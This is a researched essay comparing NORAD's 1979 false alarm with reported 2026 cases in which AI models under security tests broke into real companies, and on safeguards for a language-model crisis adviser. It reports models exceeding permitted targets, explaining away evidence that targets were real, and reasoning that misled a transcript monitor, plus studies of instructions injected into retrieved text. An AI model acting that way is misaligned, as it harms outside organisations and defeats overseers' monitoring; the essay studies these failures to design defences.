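One of Google's cases also began with a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. According to a statement quoted by Willison (2026), so did a similar case at OpenAI. Irregular may have given the same challenge to several companies' models. Opus 4.7 found accounts with test-like names already on the real company's system. Anthropic suspects that other AI systems left them, though its own other runs could have done so. Irregular's account of its investigation did not settle the matter because, as The Record noted, it did not give the total number of incidents.

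### Did the models take their targets for real?

In July Anthropic wrote that its models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the simulation. In September it withdrew this explanation as too strong, because the explanation had relied on what the models wrote in their reasoning. Its researchers had since replayed parts of the runs with altered evidence, questioned the models at different points, and examined their internal activity.

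Early in the run, Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real, and wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the date as 2026, which was probably later than the text it was trained on. When security firms' scanners installed the package, Mythos 5 treated them as scripted actors in the exercise.

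Anthropic then showed each piece of evidence separately to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the history of the run. The copies judged 79% of the evidence to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly described incoming evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. Bias may not explain the whole gap, because the fresh copies had not seen the prompt's statement that everything was simulated, and they might also have mistaken realistic simulation output for real evidence.

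How much the evidence should have changed the model's mind depends on how good it expected a simulation to be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it started with one chance in 1,000 that the prompt was wrong. If each sign of a real network is ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, three independent signs bring the chance to about even:

(1 / 999) × 10 × 10 × 10 ≈ 1

If the model expects simulations to be nearly perfect, each sign might be only 1.1 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, and it would need about 73 of them. The research model reasoned this way when it tested whether the internet was real, and it concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet.

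But doubts about the evidence can't fully explain what Mythos 5 did. Researchers replayed the moment when it chose to publish the package. Stronger signs that the network was real raised the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays either way. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish it in 22% of replays. In another test, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was proceeding despite that chance, it lowered its estimate to 1% or 2% and didn't stop.

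The research model eventually recognised a real company's name and stopped, which Anthropic had presented in July as encouraging. But when Anthropic replayed the same moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original outcome may have been lucky.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, correctly identified the company as real but wrongly assumed it had agreed to take part. A record showing that the business had existed for years made almost no difference, but a notice that access was not permitted cut the share of replays in which the model acted against the company from about 69% to 23%. The early version of Opus 4.6 never called its surroundings simulated either, but it usually described the machines it attacked as part of the exercise. A system can therefore correctly identify something as real and still misjudge whether it belongs to the exercise, as could happen with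 a real aircraft playing an enemy bomber in an air defence drill.

Google says Gemini stopped once it detected that it had reached real companies. Complex's *Google's Gemini AI Reportedly Hacked Three Companies During Security Tests* describes it as stopping after confirming access, which might only mean that it had finished. Transcripts could show which account is right. A brief search found no evidence either way for Meta's model.

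### The remedies

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July. It restarted the internal ones first, and by 31 August, when it published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it had resumed the external ones under new rules. It had also paused some higher-risk training of unreleased models for several weeks, and part of that training was still on hold.

Under the new rules, test environments have no internet access by default, and testers must check this before every evaluation. They must also have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test begins. During the test, a monitor watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the run if the model goes beyond the permitted targets.

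Another rule is that testers should write "You should not access the internet" in prompts instead of "You do not have internet access". A model that reads the second sentence can reasonably infer that anything it reaches is simulated. The first sentence remains useful even if someone connects the test to the internet by mistake, because the model has to stop when it finds that it has access.

Instructions can become less effective during a long run, though. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when researchers inserted a reminder of the permitted targets immediately before it acted, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns came between the reminder and the action. Its run had lasted more than 1,800 actions, so a sentence at the beginning might have had little effect by the end.

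Testers must also confirm that each challenge has a solution. The research model began to stray from its target after the target shut down automatically. When Anthropic replayed that moment and gave the model a permitted way to give up, it always did so within four turns. The early Opus 4.6 tried to give up after accidentally cutting off its own target, but the command for ending the task did not work. It tried seven more times during the run. For these two models, a working way to end the task might have prevented the breach even with the internet connection open.

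Anthropic found a weakness in its monitoring only when it tested it on these cases. One existing monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards, would have flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the targets as simulated. The monitor flagged about half when the reasoning was removed. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch these breaches.

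Complete isolation also limits what a test can show. According to CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*, Irregular argues that a full test of a model's abilities requires internet access. NORAD had a similar difficulty after 1980 because its separate test centre could not show whether the real warning lines worked. Anthropic allows exceptions if it and the tester can reliably detect and halt a model that goes too far. This will be hard to guarantee. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in one test, and the model still took unauthorised actions, so checking the isolation would not have helped.

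### Compared with November 1979

| | NORAD, 1979 | Security tests, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared connection | Test data could reach the live warning displays | Test machines could reach the internet |
| Unverified assumption | Test data would stay off the live displays | The test network was closed |
| What crossed the boundary | Simulated missiles | A model's actions |
| Label | Apparently none, so a test looked real | "Simulation", so real systems looked like a test |
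| Who could check | Officers with data straight from the sensors | Testers with logs, which they did not review in time |
| Time until someone noticed | Minutes | Weeks or months |
| Harm | Aircraft took off unnecessarily | Real organisations suffered break-ins |
| Cause | Investigators could not reproduce the fault | Investigators found the open connection |

In 1979 the false data reached people who could check it against other sources, but the 2026 error affected outside organisations that did not know a test was under way. Their systems really were under attack, so comparing sources would not have revealed a false alarm. The testers could have discovered the mistake, but they learned of it only when they read the records.

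In 1979 the test data apparently had no label marking it as a test, whereas in 2026 real targets were wrongly labeled as simulated, which gave the models a reason to dismiss each sign that the targets were real.

NORAD had at least recognized the danger before its 1979 false alarm. Anthropic began a large security effort in April 2026 and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but it acknowledges that it overlooked evaluations in that effort, especially those run by outside firms.

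### Why this is only indirect evidence about crisis advice

These cases are good evidence that capable organisations can mistakenly believe, even for months, that a test is isolated. The same risk applies to any exercise system with an outside connection, whether or not it uses AI.

These cases are much weaker evidence about a language-model adviser. The models had instructions to attack something, tools to do it and no human approving each step. They also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic normally adds to block such attacks. An adviser would instead write assessments that officers could question. The cases also don't establish an error rate. Anthropic's July review found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, but most of the other runs may never have encountered a real system.

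An adviser that had spent hours summarising an exercise might similarly explain away the first reports of a real attack. Anthropic's replays make this plausible, but Mythos 5 would have had to give up its task if it accepted that its target was real. An adviser might have no such reason to prefer one answer.

The later experiments address more directly whether models act differently when they think a crisis is simulated, which Payne's nuclear wargames left open. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. In every harmful run, the model had written that at least part of its surroundings was fake, which was true this time. Models may be more willing to do harm once they conclude that nothing is real. But Mythos 5's actions in the replays hardly changed when the evidence changed,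 so it may instead have called the world a simulation because it had already decided to continue.

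## Which of NORAD's safeguards would work for a language-model adviser?

NORAD kept test data off its warning displays with a separate computer centre and rules about connections, and its officers could check those displays against data straight from the sensors. A language-model adviser would need the same kinds of protection. Engineers could apply most of them to its document store and prompt, but they could not disconnect what the model had learned in training.

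Applying NORAD's safeguards to such a hypothetical adviser is an analogy, which experiments on other uses of language models support in places.

### What current policy allows

Public commitments on AI and nuclear weapons require human control but do not rule out a machine adviser. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of, and involved in, all actions critical to informing or carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. China and the United States agreed in November 2024 that humans must keep control of these weapons, as the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp note in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to involve humans in all military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should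 involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

An officer who read a model's summary before making the decision would arguably satisfy all of these commitments, even if the summary described an exercise. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former American arms control officials, therefore treats the agreement with China as only a starting point.

Scharre and Depp think the Pentagon is giving nuclear uses of AI lower priority than planning and intelligence analysis. But the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) has asked companies for AI software that would combine radar, satellite images, video and classified reports into one picture of space and missile threats. The request, DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, had a deadline of 24 September 2026 and requires "transparent reasoning, confidence scoring, and data provenance". According to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI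 to identify space and missile threats* (2026), the output would go to other machines as well as to people. The request lists machine learning, computer vision and knowledge graphs among the acceptable methods, so the software need not include a language model.

Congress has also required the Pentagon to adopt a framework for evaluating and governing advanced AI, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary*. The summary describes the framework in general terms and does not tie it to nuclear warning.

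### A separate exercise copy

The equivalent of the Off-Site Test Facility would be a second copy of the adviser with its own document store, user accounts and logs. The model would be the easiest part to copy exactly, because a trained model is a file of numbers, whereas NORAD's engineers had to keep rebuilding their replica as the 427M changed.

The software around the model needs more care. Summaries written during an exercise should go only into the exercise store, and a player's account should have no permission to write to the live one. Developers may also train later models on logs of how people used earlier ones, so an exercise could affect the next version's weights. The DIU request calls for "capture of decision-support analytics into workflows and training models". If that means training on past outputs, someone will have to exclude those from exercises.

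Planners may still want real weather and ship positions in their exercise. A one-way link could carry live data into the exercise copy. But a report of a real attack could also arrive over that link, and the players would probably take it for part of the scenario. A separate crew would therefore have to keep watching the live copy.

The separation also fails if someone pastes an exercise report into an email or a briefing, or if the boundary doesn't work as everyone assumes, as happened in the security tests of 2026. Before each exercise, testers should try to write a file from the exercise copy to the live store and confirm that they can't. The 2026 defence act may provide some of the equipment for this. LawAI, a legal research group, lists "digital sandboxes" for AI (closed test environments) among the act's notable provisions.

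### Fixing the model, its instructions and its sources

Configuration control for a language-model adviser would mean recording the exact model version, standing instructions, search settings and list of sources, and retesting the adviser after any change. A command that used a commercial model would need either its own copy or a contract that barred the supplier from updating the model without notice.

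Changes to a language model's standing instructions need as much control as changes to the model. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 configurations of language models on conflicting instructions. In one part, an email, file or other retrieved text contained an instruction that the user had not given, and the model was supposed to ignore it. Grok 4.20 passed 31% of these tests without a warning about such text and 89% with a detailed warning in its standing instructions. An administrator who deleted that warning to shorten the instructions would remove most of the protection without changing the model.

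Upgrading the model can help or hurt. In the same tests, GPT 5.4 passed 97% and the older GPT 5.2 passed 89%. But *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024), an early attempt to measure a similar ability, found that GPT-3.5 did better than GPT-4.

Testing for rare errors takes many runs. Suppose a command wants to be 95% confident that the adviser presents exercise text as real in fewer than one answer in 1,000. If it sees no errors at all, it needs n runs, where

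0.999ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 3,000

That is practical for short written answers, at least if software can grade them. The result also applies only to the kinds of question tested.

New reports arrive all the time, so the contents of the live store can't stay fixed, and engineers can control only the rules for what enters. They should test those rules on the copy by planting an exercise report in its store and checking whether it reaches an answer. Doing this on the live system would mix exercise data with real reports.

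Some of this is already law for intelligence agencies. ARI's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, an advocacy group's summary of the 2026 defence act, describes section 6602 as covering documentation of AI systems' limitations, data provenance and continued testing.

### A provenance field that the software sets

Every passage in the document store could carry a label showing its original source, when the observation was made, when the passage entered the store, and whether it is live, test or exercise data. The software would attach this label to each document before splitting it, so that every passage kept the label, and would display it to the user beside the answer.

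The model should not be responsible for reporting where a claim came from. Sutradhar and Roger found that when an unmodified model went along with a false fact in its prompt, it almost always named the prompt as the source. It named the prompt less often after they fine-tuned it on documents paired with such facts, and less often still after they trained it further against mentioning the source. They intended this result, but a developer who rewarded smooth, confident briefings might produce it by accident.

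Summaries need a mark too. The safest rule is to mark any text as exercise data if even one of the passages behind it was. Unfortunately such marks spread quickly. Suppose one passage in 1,000 comes from an exercise, and each summary draws on 20 passages chosen at random:

| Text | Original passages behind it | Chance that it carries an exercise mark |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | 20 | 2% |
| Summary of 20 summaries | 400 | 33% |
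| Summary of 20 of those | 8,000 | 99.97% |

After three rounds nearly everything carries the exercise mark, so users would soon learn to ignore it. Filtering out exercise passages before the model receives them is better, with the inherited mark kept as a sign that the filter has failed. Like the switches that cleared simulated aircraft from radar screens in 2001, the filter would also hide real information wrongly marked as exercise data.

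### Do models respect marks in a prompt?

If a marked exercise passage reaches the model, the mark may not help much. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) gave models a factual question with one relevant document among 15 irrelevant ones. Each document carried a web address as its source, and in some tests the relevant one came from a fan fiction site. The instructions told the models to ignore untrustworthy sources and to admit when they had no reliable answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best but still answered from the fan fiction 71% of the time. The other four models in the main results did so more than 90% of the time.

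The models did far better when the prompt also contained a reliable document that gave a different answer. OpenAI's o3 then went wrong in 3% to 8% of cases, compared with nearly 100% without one. The danger is greatest when there is no live report to contradict the exercise data, so an adviser's software should always include the latest live report on the subject, even if nothing has happened.

The models did worse at writing summaries than at answering questions. Gemini's reasoning described the fan fiction as "creative writing, not a factual source", but Gemini still named a grant programme that appeared only in the fan fiction. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better, but a report from a military headquarters looks much more trustworthy than fan fiction.

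Exercise documents may also contain instructions, such as one telling players to treat every report as real. On average, the models that McCauley and colleagues tested ignored unauthorised instructions in retrieved text 70% of the time, but only 45% of the time when the instruction was to misreport information. Detailed warnings raised the overall average from 63% to 76%, but the choice of model mattered more. Claude Opus 4.6 passed every test with or without a warning, while one Qwen 3 model passed about 5% either way.

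*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) used a stricter measure. It gave six models two conflicting tasks and counted a response as a success only if it exactly matched the answer the system's instructions required.

| What the model had to do | Models | Share of successes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to answer when fan fiction was the only source | 5 | 0–29% | Ahdritz and Kleiman |
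| Prefer a reliable source to fan fiction | 5 | 62–98% | Ahdritz and Kleiman |
| Keep to the system's rules when a user asked it to break them | 32 | 85% on average | McCauley and colleagues |
| Ignore instructions in retrieved text | 32 | 70% on average | McCauley and colleagues |
| Produce exactly the answer the system required | 6 | 10–55% | *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* |

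The low figures in the last row include answers in which the model chose the right task but made a mistake in doing it. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) defines a more worrying kind of failure, in which the model's reasoning correctly identifies which instruction has priority but its answer doesn't follow that instruction. An officer who saw from an adviser's reasoning that it had identified the exercise mark would therefore still have to check the answer.

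Duplicates can also undermine a mark. In experiments by Schuster and colleagues, repetition swayed the models even when both copies of a claim, shown in separate tables, came from the same source. When the researchers merged two agreeing sources into one table, the models kept their original preference for the government source. Software could similarly merge identical reports before the model reads them, but reworded copies are harder to detect. Telling the models that repetition should not influence them helped, but usually not enough.

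### People who see the sensor data directly

Independent confirmation works, as it did in November 1979, even if nobody knows what has gone wrong inside the system. It can expose a false launch report whether the adviser got it from an old exercise, learned it in training or made it up.

Checking a language-model adviser's assessment against the sensor data works only if some people see that data without the model in between. They should also record their own assessment before reading the adviser's, since a fluent summary could influence what they notice. According to Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, American early-warning systems still rely on human operators to interpret the data, so the people needed for this check are already in place.

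New software could weaken this protection even if no people were removed from the process. The DIU request describes a system that uses one combined picture to produce both displays for operators and data for other machines. If simulated data entered that picture, it would affect both the operators' screens and any adviser that drew on the picture, so comparing the two would not reveal the error. Asking a second language model would not help if it searched the same document store as the first.

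Agahi suggests that AI could recognise some false warnings, for example by spotting unusual patterns in a faulty sensor's readings. That might have worked on the erratic numbers of June 1980, but it would be much less useful against a realistic simulated attack.

Many of an adviser's claims can't be checked against sensors. Radar can show whether a missile is in the air, but no instrument measures whether the other side's leaders intend to fire one. A model that had learned from wargames to expect escalation could mislead people most on questions about intent. The best check may be officials who know those leaders and can talk to them.

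### Wargame text in the model's weights

NORAD could take a test tape off a computer and know that the data was gone. Deleting a wargame record from the training files doesn't remove what a language model has already learned from it. That learning is spread through billions of numbers that also encode everything else the model can do, so a developer can't simply find and remove the part that came from the wargame.

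*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026), a philosophical paper, predicts that training should preserve the patterns of a kind of writing more consistently than the identity of its sources. A model could then learn how situation reports describe an attack without keeping any record that the reports came from an exercise. The prediction is based on argument rather than experiment, but it fits what the training loss rewards.

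The most direct approach is to remove wargames from the training data. Suppose a developer has a million pages of military text, of which 10,000 come from wargames. A filter that recognises 99% of the wargame pages removes 9,900 and misses 100. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other pages, it deletes 9,900 pages of genuine material. Many of those would probably be reports and histories of real crises, which look the most like wargames and are among the most useful pages for training an adviser.

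A command that starts with a commercial model also cannot apply the filter to the training the supplier has already done, only to its own fine-tuning.

Source labels in training are a weaker remedy, since Slocum and colleagues found that models can absorb plausible claims from documents marked as false. Planners could instead mark the content itself by using ship and place names from a reserved list that no real report would contain. These names would survive copying and summarising. Nobody appears to have tested this approach, and it has drawbacks, since crews would practise with unfamiliar names and the model could still learn from the scenarios how crises supposedly unfold.

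A command could also keep two models, one trained on wargames for use in exercises and one trained without wargames for use in real crises. That would double the work of testing and maintenance. Officers would also practice with a model that may behave differently from the one they would use in a crisis, and the crisis model would never have been used in an exercise.

The lack of rehearsal is less serious for a language model than for a person. Prompts don't change a model's weights, so testers can run an exact copy of the live adviser through thousands of simulated crises, then delete the exercise store and leave the live version as it was. They would find many of the adviser's faults this way, but it would not improve unless someone changed its training or instructions. If staff added their lessons from the exercises to its instructions, they could also introduce the wargames' assumptions.

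It is probably best to keep wargame records out of the command's own fine-tuning and supply them only in the prompt, and only during exercises. In Sutradhar and Roger's tests, a model abandoned a false fact more readily under questioning when the fact was only in its prompt than when the researchers had trained the model on it. Engineers can also find and delete a passage in a document store.

### An invented case: last year's launchers

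The following case is invented. During a crisis between two nuclear powers, an officer asks the adviser whether the other side has moved its mobile missile launchers out of their garrison. Clouds have covered the area since the previous day, so the latest live report contains no observations of it.

The document store also contains a page from an exercise the year before: "Twelve launchers left the garrison at 04.10. Destination unknown." The garrison is real, because the planners used a real map. The software split the document into single pages, and only the first page gave the exercise's name and date. A staff member later pasted the two sentences into a briefing on writing clear reports, so the store contains them twice.

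| Safeguard | Page from the exercise | Copy in the briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Separate exercise store | Stops it | No effect, because the briefing belongs in the live store |
| Retesting after a change of sources | Finds it if a test question concerns launchers | The same, but only if the briefing arrived before the test |
| Filter that removes exercise data | Stops it if the software marked every page | Misses it, because the field describes the briefing as a real document |
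| Date shown beside the answer | Shows that the observation is a year old | Shows that the briefing is months old |
| The model's own judgement | Unreliable, because no live report contradicts the page | Unreliable for the same reason |
| Asking the people who study the satellite images | They have seen no launchers leave, but cannot see the garrison | The same |

The separate store is the best protection against the original page, but it doesn't keep out the copy. A simple rule that answers about current events may use only observations dated within the past two days would keep out both passages, unless someone pastes the old text into a new document during the crisis.

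If all the safeguards fail, the officer might read this answer: "Two reports indicate that twelve launchers left the garrison at 04.10. Their location is unknown. Recent satellite images do not contradict this." The answer is a fair summary of the passages the model received. It contains no strange numbers, and "04.10" appears to mean that morning. An officer who believed it might recommend a higher alert, and the other side could notice and raise its own alert in response.

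Adding more safeguards that all use the exercise field would help less than it seems to. Suppose the filter, the model and the person reading the screen each miss one marked passage in ten. If their mistakes are independent, only one marked passage in 1,000 gets past all three. But if 5% of exercise passages have lost their mark, all three checks miss them, and about one exercise passage in 20 gets through.

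Telephoning the image analysts does not depend on the field. They cannot say where the launchers are, and because the garrison is under cloud, the lack of a sighting proves little. But the officer can also ask who saw twelve launchers leave at 04.10, and with what sensor. Nobody will be able to answer, which is a good reason to distrust the summary before anyone raises the alert.
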